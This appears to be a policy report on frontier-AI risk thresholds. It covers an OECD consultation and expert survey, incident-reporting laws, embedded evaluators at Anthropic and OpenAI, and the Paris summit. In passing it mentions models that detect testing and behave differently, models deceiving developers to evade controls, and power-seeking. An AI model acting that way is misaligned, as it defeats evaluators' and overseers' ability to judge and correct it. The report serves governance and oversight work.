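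Medicines regulation comes closest to the monitoring that the 15 respondents asked for. A manufacturer must keep collecting data on side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and the regulator can change its view of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. By contrast, the company frameworks that Behrens and Özcan reviewed in October 2024 dealt mainly with whether to release a model.

They also describe a failure of outside inspection. Two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people, after an automatic flight-control feature reacted to faulty sensor data and forced them into a dive. Boeing had not shared critical information about the feature with regulators or pilots. American aviation had strict limits and a powerful regulator, but neither could do much about a danger Boeing had not disclosed.

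Behrens and Özcan argue that the usual roles are reversed in AI. When they wrote, companies decided how much risk was acceptable and how to measure it, and public bodies tested models only if a company let them.

### Where the comparison may fail

Behrens and Özcan accept that no other industry resembles advanced AI in all its main features. Some participants in the OECD's study went further and warned that AI's technical complexity and uncertainty make other industries' standards insufficient.

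The most obvious problem is a lack of evidence, as it was with the aviation limit. Reactors run for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. Nobody could reliably tell whether a model met a limit of 10^-4 per model-year, however precise that limit looked. The British approach is easier to apply to AI because a safety case can rest on several kinds of evidence. It still needs a regulator who can recognise a bad argument, and the science for judging arguments about AI is less settled.

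A medicine also has a stated use, so the FDA can compare its benefits and side effects for patients with a particular disease. A single AI model may write software, answer medical questions and help with chemistry. Each use has its own benefits and dangers, so approval for one would give regulators little information about the others.

The timing of inspection is another difference. Regulators often concentrate on the moment when a product reaches the market, but an AI model can be dangerous before its release. This does not invalidate the comparison, since a nuclear operator needs a licence to build a plant as well as to run it. A government could in principle require a licence to train a model.

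Unlike a valve, some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which may be the hardest difference to deal with. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and an inspector may also need to examine the model's training and everyday use.

These differences are mainly a reason not to copy the numbers. The separation of roles is easier to copy, because a company has the same reason to underestimate its own risks whether it builds reactors or AI models.

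### Reporting duties in 2026

Lawmakers have since made some reporting compulsory. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, and must report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to send a first report within a set time of learning that their model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They also send the Commission's AI Office a risk report for each model that meets the threshold.

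California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

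Most of these deadlines start when something goes wrong, but the respondent who wanted three bodies notified asked for a warning when a model crosses a threshold, before it has harmed anyone. The EU's two-week rule requires such a warning for a compute threshold. The Californian law also falls short of the certification that five respondents wanted, because it requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but not to hire any.

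### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can report only what it has noticed, and outside testers used to see very little of what the company saw. Behrens and Özcan mention that when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, an outside group assessing the model's alignment had not had enough time to finish its tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, objected that such testing misses dangers that arise while the company uses the model internally. Such testing also shows little about the company's own monitoring and procedures, which can matter as much as the model.

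Anthropic gave outsiders much closer access in October 2026, when six staff of METR, the non-profit evaluator, received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. METR can examine that material and publish its conclusions.

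Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified but may not reveal what Anthropic removed, so readers could learn of a dispute without being able to settle it. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations.

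OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. The agreements that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November give four organisations access for specific tasks:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within that run.
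- Transluce, in a pilot that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* puts at six weeks, is reviewing how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Apollo faces tighter limits on what it can publish about OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still tell readers that it declined and how that limited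 Apollo's conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from researchers that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that OpenAI has met a weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

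Some delay before publication is reasonable. If an evaluator discovers a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, publishing it at once could help attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is that a company's tests are poor. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which it handles mainly by warning the developer in advance, from most flaws in a model's behaviour. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Certification would need similar rules for evaluators, as well as a standard for models to meet.

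Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff may see as much as a bank examiner does, but an examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish that view, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model unless a regulator with its own powers, such as the European Commission, stepped in.

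## Did the invited experts agree with the public respondents?

The invited experts agreed with most of what the public respondents suggested. They supported capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines, but were close to neutral on whether any threshold should depend on training compute. Like most of the public respondents, they thought compute should not be the only basis for a threshold.

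### How the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts by email to rate 98 statements about thresholds. They extended the deadline three times, and 166 people (43.8%) took part. Of the invitees, 268 belonged to the OECD.AI expert network, whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network, at institutions such as MIT, Cambridge, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their median citation count was 2,250. The OECD's summary of the November 2024 meeting attributes all 166 responses to the network, which could be true only if none of the 111 researchers outside it replied.

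Participants first read definitions of the main terms. They then rated statements grouped under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds and when to check whether a system exceeds them. The scale had five points, from -2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly agree). Participants could also answer "I don't know" and explain their answers in writing. Schuett and colleagues reported the average rating, called the mean agreement (M), along with percentages and the spread of answers. They considered the sample too small for further statistical analysis.

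Respondents could skip any statement. About 160 people rated the statements under the first question and about 113 rated those under the last, so the later scores come from a smaller group. Schuett and colleagues count 116 people who finished and 55 who did not, which adds up to 171 instead of 166. A count of 50 who did not finish would give 166.

The reported percentages for sector, gender and country all fit a total of 116 participants. On that basis, 30 worked in academia, 28 in the public sector, 25 in the private sector, 24 in civil society and nine elsewhere. About 61% of participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France.

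Some participants had close ties to the project. Those who agreed to be named include two people from the OECD and two from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett works. Markus Anderljung, one of the two from the Centre, co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the source of several of the survey's definitions. Four Microsoft employees share one entry in the list, so a single response may represent a team.

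### Support for each type of threshold

For each of the four main types, the experts rated whether some thresholds should take that form. For most of the types, they also rated what a company should do after crossing a threshold.

| Type | Some thresholds should be of this type | Notify the government | Notify an independent public body | Pause development and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.79 | No statement |
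| Capability threshold | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.83, if the company cannot put adequate mitigations in place |
| Red line | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Risk threshold | 1.07 | No statement | No statement | No statement |

Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines scored almost the same, so their order means little. The large gap is between these three and compute thresholds. Support for notifying outsiders is lowest for compute thresholds, higher for capability thresholds and highest for red lines, the strictest of the three.

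In their executive summary, Schuett and colleagues write that experts agreed companies should report crossing a threshold, but not on what else they should do. The averages suggest that experts agreed on more than reporting. They more strongly supported additional mitigations after a model crosses a capability threshold (1.23) and a pause after it crosses a red line (1.27) than telling the public that a system had exceeded a threshold (0.81).

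Answers also varied most on whether some thresholds should depend on compute, with a standard deviation of 0.97. If half of a group chose "somewhat agree" and the other half "somewhat disagree", the standard deviation would be 1. Answers varied almost as much on the next two issues, which were whether capability thresholds should determine a pause in development (0.958) and whether open models, whose weights are broadly available, need separate thresholds (0.945).

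Researchers are similarly divided. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some papers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some recommend avoiding them, and others recommend using them only with measures more closely tied to risk.

The experts agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20), and agreed less strongly that it should identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68). The second idea scored higher than having compute thresholds at all (0.28), which is odd because using compute to identify systems requires a threshold. Some experts may have accepted compute thresholds once they saw a limited purpose for them. Others may have meant that if governments adopt these thresholds, they should use them only as a filter.

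The experts also had no clear view on how many compute thresholds there should be. They leaned against a single threshold (-0.53) but only weakly supported having at least two (0.24). These two statements received the most "I don't know" answers in the survey, at 12.4% and 13.7%.

### The highest and lowest scores

| Statement, in paraphrase | M |
|---|---|
| **Highest** | |
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
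| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce what companies must do above a threshold | 1.46 |
| **Lowest** | |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | -0.42 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | -0.53 |
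| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | -0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments eventually | -1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | -1.43 |

The two highest and two lowest scores reflect the same distrust of companies judging themselves. The experts also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Participants in a separate expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), likewise stressed external scrutiny.

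The experts preferred to have thresholds set by panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were neutral on having governments set the outer limits and companies fill in the details (-0.03). When asked who should contribute, they rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and the general public lowest (0.66), with AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04) in between. Academics were the largest group among those who finished the survey, which may have raised the score for academic and research institutions.

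The experts preferred to have accredited third parties (1.28) check whether a system exceeds a threshold, rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Accreditation evidently mattered to the experts, since a statement that would let auditors do the checking with or without it scored only 0.46.

They wanted these checks before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30). Checks during training scored 0.83 and checks before training 0.46. One of the main advantages of compute thresholds is that they allow action before training begins, so people who saw little need for checks that early had less reason to value these thresholds.

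The experts wanted thresholds to rest on explicit arguments (1.42) but were less sure which arguments to use. For capability thresholds, they favoured threat models (1.05) over studies of how much a model improves human performance (0.61). For risk thresholds, they mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), though they also agreed somewhat that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82). They were neutral on basing acceptable risk on the risks people take in everyday life, such as driving (-0.02).

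The experts had no common view on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically stop a release. Their answers averaged exactly zero on the statement that, because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule, such as a ban on deployment. That average doesn't prove the group split in half, but most people probably took a side and roughly balanced each other out, because the statement was not among the five with the most neutral answers or the five with the most "I don't know" answers. The experts did agree that a system that exceeds a risk threshold should be examined further, which was one of the most popular ideas in the survey.

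### The gap between companies and everyone else

Participants from the private sector were less supportive of several statements than everyone else. Schuett and colleagues list five:

| Statement, in paraphrase | Private sector | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 | -0.955 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | -0.417 | 0.515 | -0.932 |
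| If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company should notify an independent public body | 0.5 | 1.333 | -0.833 |
| The limitations of model evaluations make it hard to set and check capability thresholds | 0.667 | 1.455 | -0.788 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 | -0.78 |

Schuett and colleagues describe the private sector as tending to disagree with using compute to select systems for scrutiny, but its average of -0.167 is close to neutral. This gap is -0.955, which lies outside its printed confidence interval of -0.148 to -0.43, so the interval must contain a misprint. The lower end should be -1.48, which puts the gap exactly in the middle.

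Only about 25 of the 116 people who gave their sector (21.6%) worked in the private sector, and the comparison may have used even fewer. All five private-sector averages are multiples of 1/12 (-0.417 is -5/12, for example), and the averages for everyone else are all multiples of 1/33 (0.788 is 26/33). This suggests that the team compared 12 people from the private sector with 33 others, perhaps because it kept only those who had rated every statement.

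Groups twice as large could have produced the same averages, but only if the ratings behind each of the ten averages added up to an even number, which has a chance of about one in 1,000. The confidence intervals are also too wide for groups that large, given how little the answers varied.

If there were 12 people, their ratings of compute as a trigger for scrutiny added up to -2, so one person switching from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" would have raised the average to zero. The gap would still have been 0.788, so it does not depend on one person, but 12 people can't represent a whole sector. The private sector also includes more than AI developers. The named participants included employees of Microsoft, Google and IBM, but also of the accounting and consulting firm PwC.

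Chance is another possible explanation. With 98 statements, about five gaps would appear significant at the usual 95% level even if the two groups held identical views. A rough calculation from the corrected interval suggests the largest gap would be borderline significant after a strict adjustment for the number of comparisons.

An earlier survey shows why the adjustment matters. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what leading AI developers should do to make their work safer, and 51 replied. Staff of those developers agreed with the survey's statements more on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16), but after a correction for multiple comparisons, sectors did not differ significantly on any single statement.

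The pattern in the 2024 survey is still plausible, because companies would bear most of the cost of extra scrutiny and notification, and their staff may have more confidence in their own model evaluations. The pattern is a good reason to survey more companies, but it is too little evidence to conclude that industry as a whole opposes compute thresholds.

### What the wording did to the answers

Schuett and colleagues report that participants were divided over whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, but the survey never asked this. The evidence comes from written comments, so nobody knows how many participants had doubts. Four objected that the fixed answers suited people who accepted the survey's assumptions and terms. Others noted that the statements focused more on single models than on larger systems or interactions between systems, or that they seemed to assume more capability always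 means more risk.

People may also have read the terms differently despite the definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, uses "risk thresholds" for what other sources call capability thresholds. "Future-proof" could mean a threshold that never needs changing or one that regulators update often. The survey's full statement specified periodic updates, so the score of 1.47 is best read as support for updating thresholds.

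Some statements combined a reason with a recommendation. The one about strict decision rules began with the premise that risk estimates are unreliable. Someone could disagree with it because they trusted the estimates, or because they wanted a strict rule despite distrusting them. The statement against relying on compute alone began with the premise that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so its score of 1.20 doesn't show how many experts would have raised that objection themselves.

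The agree-disagree format may have raised the scores. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017), a review of research on survey scales, reports evidence that people tend to agree with statements on such scales. Questions whose answer options name the thing being measured ("How good or bad is your health?") give better data. A score slightly above zero, such as the 0.28 for compute, might therefore reflect no real support. Comparisons between scores in the same survey are safer, provided the tendency affects the statements about equally.

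In 2024, the experts disagreed on average with at least seven of the 98 statements. The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues used the same scale, and all 50 of its statements had positive averages.

Some of the near-duplicate statements allow a rough check of consistency. Two statements, under different questions, proposed basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, and they scored 0.56 and 0.54. The answers about the number of risk thresholds were less consistent. Experts supported one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), but were neutral on having two tiers made up of exactly those thresholds (0.02). Perhaps they took "two tiers" to rule out any more, since a statement proposing more than two scored 0.50.

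Anyone using the paper's chart of all the answers should also check its labels. Three panel titles do not match their contents:

| Panel title | What the panel actually shows |
|---|---|
| Question 10: who should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | Actions to take after a system exceeds a threshold |
| Question 11: what actions may be warranted | Statements about adequate mitigations |
| Question 12: what mitigations would be adequate | Who should verify |

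The questionnaire in the paper's appendix pairs the questions and statements correctly.

### The two exercises side by side

Nobody can convert a count of comments into an average rating, but the two exercises covered many of the same issues.

| Issue | Public consultation (45 participants) | Expert survey (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds by themselves | 3 thought them sufficient | 1.20 that they should not determine unacceptable risk alone |
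| Some role for compute | 26 wanted it combined with other types, 4 strongly opposed it | 0.28 for having some compute thresholds |
| Capability thresholds | 19 suggested them | 1.13 |
| Risk thresholds | 13 suggested them | 1.07 |
| Red lines | 3 suggested one, for self-replication | 1.01 |
| Deployment context and users | 14 suggested them | 0.94 for thresholds based on such "other factors" |
| Outside checks | 5 wanted licensing or certification | 1.28 for verification by accredited third parties |
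| A say for the public | 8 suggested public consultation | 0.66 for public input |

The experts and the public seem to disagree most about whether to have compute thresholds at all. Most public respondents with a recorded position accepted some role for compute, but the experts were nearly neutral. How the analysts labelled the comments may explain part of the difference. In their discussion, Schuett and colleagues summarise the public view as being that if governments adopt compute thresholds, they should adopt other types too. Some of the 26 may have been describing how to limit compute thresholds that already existed in law, without much enthusiasm for them. The experts' higher score for compute as a trigger for scrutiny (0.68) is compatible with that position.

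The opposite happened with red lines. Only three public respondents proposed one, but the experts supported them almost as strongly as capability thresholds once they saw the idea in writing. Few public respondents mentioned outside checks when asked what should follow a threshold, but external verification received the survey's highest score. The consultation gave no count for pausing development, but the experts supported it where safeguards were inadequate or a model had crossed a red line. The low counts for these measures in the consultation are therefore poor evidence that people opposed them.

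Some people are named in both lists, and the two groups also overlap through CAIDP, which answered the consultation as an organisation and had a staff member or associate, Merve Hickok, in the survey. Agreement between the groups is therefore only partly independent.

The public respondents also raised ideas that the experts were not asked to rate. Six respondents mentioned data quality and 11 mentioned the autonomy of AI systems, but the expert survey had no separate statement on either. The largest omission was liability. Thirteen respondents wanted accountability and liability rules for systems above a threshold, which was the second most common answer about what should happen when a system exceeds one. None of the survey's 16 statements on this covered who should pay if the system causes harm.

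## What happened to the findings at the Paris summit and after?

On 14 November 2024, six weeks after the consultation closed, the study team presented preliminary results to the Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's summary of the meeting lists most of the same points of agreement as the later paper, including the need for outside verification, and notes disagreement about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

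The summary does not mention training compute, although one of the OECD's six questions was about compute, as was the most divisive statement in the expert survey. Anyone who read only the summary would have missed the study's main dispute. The presenters or the person who wrote the summary may have left compute out.

### Is a threshold the right tool?

Members of the group asked when, if ever, a threshold is a good way to govern a particular risk, a question that was not in the consultation or the survey. They wanted any use of a threshold to have a well-reasoned basis. They gave speed limits as an example of a good fit, because the risk rises substantially above a certain speed.

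Towns set speed limits because drivers and police need a number, even though there is no speed at which the danger suddenly jumps. The energy in a crash grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 60 km/h carries 44% more energy than one at 50 km/h. A threshold is therefore still possible when risk rises smoothly, but the exact number is partly a matter of convenience. Thresholds are harder to defend where the danger depends mainly on how people use a system. Participants said that thresholds would have to take account of specific applications and sectors, which a single number for a model can't do.

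The distinction some experts drew between tolerating a risk and measuring it also affects how people can settle a disagreement. Suppose two governments both refuse to accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people. They may still disagree about whether a particular model exceeds that limit, and better evidence could settle that. But if they agree on the model's risk and only one finds it acceptable, more testing won't resolve the disagreement. Someone who calls risk thresholds unworkable could mean either problem.

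Some experts also saw a significant gap between what researchers know how to measure and what they would like to measure, and asked for more work on metrics.

### The Paris session

On 7 February 2025, three days before leaders gathered for the AI Action Summit, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour official side event at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, in the suburb of Palaiseau. The event page, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, describes what the 27 countries had agreed in Seoul as an "ambition to identify thresholds", which is more accurate than the wording of the OECD's call.

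Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI division and co-wrote the study, presented the survey. Robert Trager, another co-author, then moderated two panels.

| Panel | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Why (or why not) thresholds? | Jan Brauner (EU AI Office), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Malcolm Murray (SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management), Veronique Rouyer (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency), Peng Wei (an aerospace engineer at George Washington University) |
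| Setting thresholds in practice | Lewis Ho (Google DeepMind), Jade Leung (UK AI Safety Institute), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems), Maeve Ryan (Meta) |

The organisers later summarised the discussion on the OECD's blog without attributing any argument to a speaker, so readers can't tell which points came from companies and which from regulators or critics.

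Much of the discussion was about whether risk thresholds for AI could use precise probabilities like those nuclear and aviation regulators use. Some participants raised the familiar problems that incident data is scarce and AI systems have many uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

That reply deals with the scarcity of data better than with the range of uses. A young industry can set a limit before it has a long record of accidents, and the limit may push it to collect better data. But in the 1970s American researchers could estimate the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, for which they had some evidence. A language model has no comparable list of parts and, unlike a reactor, can gain new uses with each customer request.

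Participants thought thresholds were useful when someone could check a system against them. Capability thresholds meet this condition fairly well, since governments and others outside the developer can also run model evaluations. Participants also valued studies with human subjects for tracking known risks and finding new ones, and thought they could help people outside AI join the debate.

Several participants worried about translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold, the step that was very sensitive to uncertain estimates in the hypothetical cyberattack example above. The organisers reported that uncertainty about this kind of modelling had already led developers to take different approaches.

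Developers agreed more about which dangers to cover. Participants noticed that company frameworks often set thresholds for the same three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and AI autonomy. Some participants warned against holding all three to the same standard of evidence, because cybercrime is well established while the risks from autonomy are newer.

Participants also warned of groupthink. People prioritise different risks depending on their expertise and position, so a list that seems obvious to developers and safety researchers may leave out harms that matter more to others. Participants wanted developers to reassess the three areas regularly against a broad range of possible harms. The warning was reasonable, since companies that read one another's frameworks can agree without each checking the list independently. The agreement was also less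 stable than it looked, as Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its list a year later.

The last theme was who should decide "how safe is safe enough". Participants acknowledged that any answer involves value judgements and that numbers can obscure them. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to be continuously involved.

The organisers ended their account with three groups of open questions:

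- **Measurement.** Which methods of accounting and evaluation suit each type of threshold, and how can regulators make thresholds harder to game?
- **Coordination.** How can specialists in AI and in other fields work together on thresholds and build consensus?
- **Response.** What does effective governance of thresholds look like, and what should happen when a system crosses one?

The consultation's fourth question asked about measurement and its fifth asked about the response. The organisers were still asking for help with both after 45 members of the public and 166 experts had given their views.

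### What Paris did with Seoul's ambition

In *AI risk thresholds*, written before the summit, the think tank CFG called on the attending countries to agree that the world needs standard thresholds for advanced AI, adopt interim ones, agree on definitions of terms such as "frontier AI" and "deception", and commit to creating national AI regulators by the end of 2025.

CFG's interim thresholds would have combined a limit on training compute with a few dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological agents, self-replication, and altering and improving the model's own code. They would have been qualitative at first, with experts turning them into numbers where possible. CFG argued that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty. It cited radiology and food safety as precedents, where authorities have used expert consensus to set interim limits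 when experimental data was scarce.

The proposal did not specify whether a model had to both exceed the compute limit and have a dangerous capability, or whether either was enough. If both were required, the thresholds would not cover small models with dangerous capabilities, but if either were enough, they would cover many large models with no known dangerous capability. CFG also wanted future AI summits to revise the thresholds regularly, so the plan depended on governments continuing to use those meetings for safety.

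The leaders did not adopt the plan. Their statement, which Canada's Prime Minister and others published, does not mention thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had stated an ambition to develop proposals on them before the Paris summit. It focuses on public-interest AI, sustainable development and narrowing digital divides. The leaders wanted AI to be "safe" and "secure", and they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but they did not say when a risk becomes severe or who should decide.

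According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, though both had signed the Seoul statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process also did not sign it.

Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing the declaration. A British spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. American officials reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its language on inclusivity and diversity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as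 it's taking off".

The text that the two countries rejected did not address thresholds, so their refusals did not prevent an agreement on them. Britain may have complained because it wanted the text to say more about severe risks, since a British government institute had co-hosted the thresholds session that same week. But the reported explanation did not mention thresholds.

### The full paper

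Schuett and colleagues published the full results on 29 August 2025, almost 11 months after the consultation closed and more than six months after the summit. Three of the six authors worked at the OECD, and the other three at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The paper included the dispute over training compute, which the November summary had left out. It also listed disagreement over whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, the question the expert group had raised. Schuett and colleagues suggested further work on detailed threat models, a structured process for setting up stakeholder panels, ways for accredited outsiders to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold, and measures against conflicts of interest. They did not recommend a specific threshold or present the survey as a vote that governments should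 follow.

The paper's timing limited what it could affect. It came out a month after the European Commission published its code of practice and guidelines for general-purpose models, both of which it cites. California's governor signed SB 53 a month after the paper came out, but most of the work on that law was already over by then. The people who wrote these texts could have heard the preliminary results, and one of the Paris panellists worked at the EU AI Office. The findings could therefore have influenced European policy, but the panellist's job is not evidence that anyone there used them.

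### Red lines and scenarios

At the expert group's November 2024 meeting, Yuko Harayama of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that had partnered with the OECD that year, presented three possible projects for 2025. One would have examined red lines in high-risk industries and identified some for AI that were technically achievable and politically feasible. The others covered AI agents and "safe AI by design", meaning building safety into a system from the start.

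One expert called the red-lines project particularly timely, because the first provisions of the EU AI Act would apply from February 2025 and someone would have to work out where its bans applied. The same expert suggested studying the side effects of bans, which can also prevent useful applications. But the discussion moved to scenarios, which members saw as the group's comparative advantage. Some scenarios would cover how AI capabilities might develop, and others how AI might affect particular sectors such as healthcare or education.

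The OECD did produce scenarios of the first kind. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) sets out ways AI could progress, based on expert views and other evidence. Such scenarios can help a government decide which capabilities to prepare for, but they don't establish how much risk it should accept. Work on agents also continued, and the OECD says GPAI ministers highlighted it among their priorities in 2026. The red-lines project does not appear to have led to an OECD publication.

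In September 2025, the OECD published *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* on its AI website, but the article came from civil society and carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the OECD's views. It supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

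The article defines red lines as prohibited uses, such as mass surveillance, and prohibited behaviours, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas the OECD study defined them by capability. Under the article's definition, a model could have the knowledge to help with a weapon without crossing a red line if it reliably refused.

The article also proposes an answer to the measurement problem that troubled the Paris participants. Under its proposal, regulators would first set the required level of safety and then make developers prove that they meet it, as nuclear regulators do, even if nobody yet knows how to prove it. A developer who couldn't prove this would have to redesign the system.

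This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer instead of the public, which is attractive if the possible harm is irreversible. But the article says that developers of many current language models "probably" could not prove compliance, so strict enforcement might keep most of those models off the market, including many that would never have crossed a line.

The lines would also need precise definitions. For undue power-seeking, the article suggests a test along the lines of whether an action makes a system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. An AI agent that installed much faster software to finish a task might fail that test. To address this difficulty, the article proposes marking out clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrowing the grey area between them.

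### A question about thresholds for companies

The OECD's most direct later work on thresholds is a question in a voluntary questionnaire. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 later asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring who follows the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* dates the resulting questionnaire's launch to 7 February 2025, the same day as the Paris session on thresholds.

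The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked organisations how they define and classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but did not ask about thresholds. Organisations submitted 25 reports in the first round, and the OECD examined 20 of them in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025).

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and many smaller firms. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 were to feed into the next review.

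The OECD's new questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, introduces thresholds at the start. Organisations can tick a box if they require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability, for example in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy. They can then explain, in answer to an open question, how they define the thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered "unreasonable". Those without formal thresholds may describe their policies or decision criteria instead.

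A note to the open question gives two examples of thresholds, one based on capabilities and the other on the severity of harm, judged by its impact, scale and reversibility. The note does not mention training compute. It also omits probability, so a company could describe in detail the harm it considers severe without saying how likely that harm must be before it acts.

If enough developers reply, the OECD will be able to compare how they define thresholds in practice, whereas the 2024 study mostly collected opinions about how developers should define them. But the OECD is only asking companies to describe their thresholds, and it does not appear to have issued any guidance on where to set them.

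### Evidence of influence

There is no clear evidence that any law, standard or official guidance is based on the consultation or the survey. The organisers made the most visible use of the results, at the November meeting and the Paris session.

If the findings influenced later work, the most likely place is the second Hiroshima questionnaire, which the OECD wrote after the study, with time to use the results. Eunseo Dana Choi, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, lists the consultation, the Paris panel and the second questionnaire on a personal web page, *Projects*. Choi's involvement in both the study and the questionnaire made it easy for ideas to pass from one to the other, but it does not show that they did.

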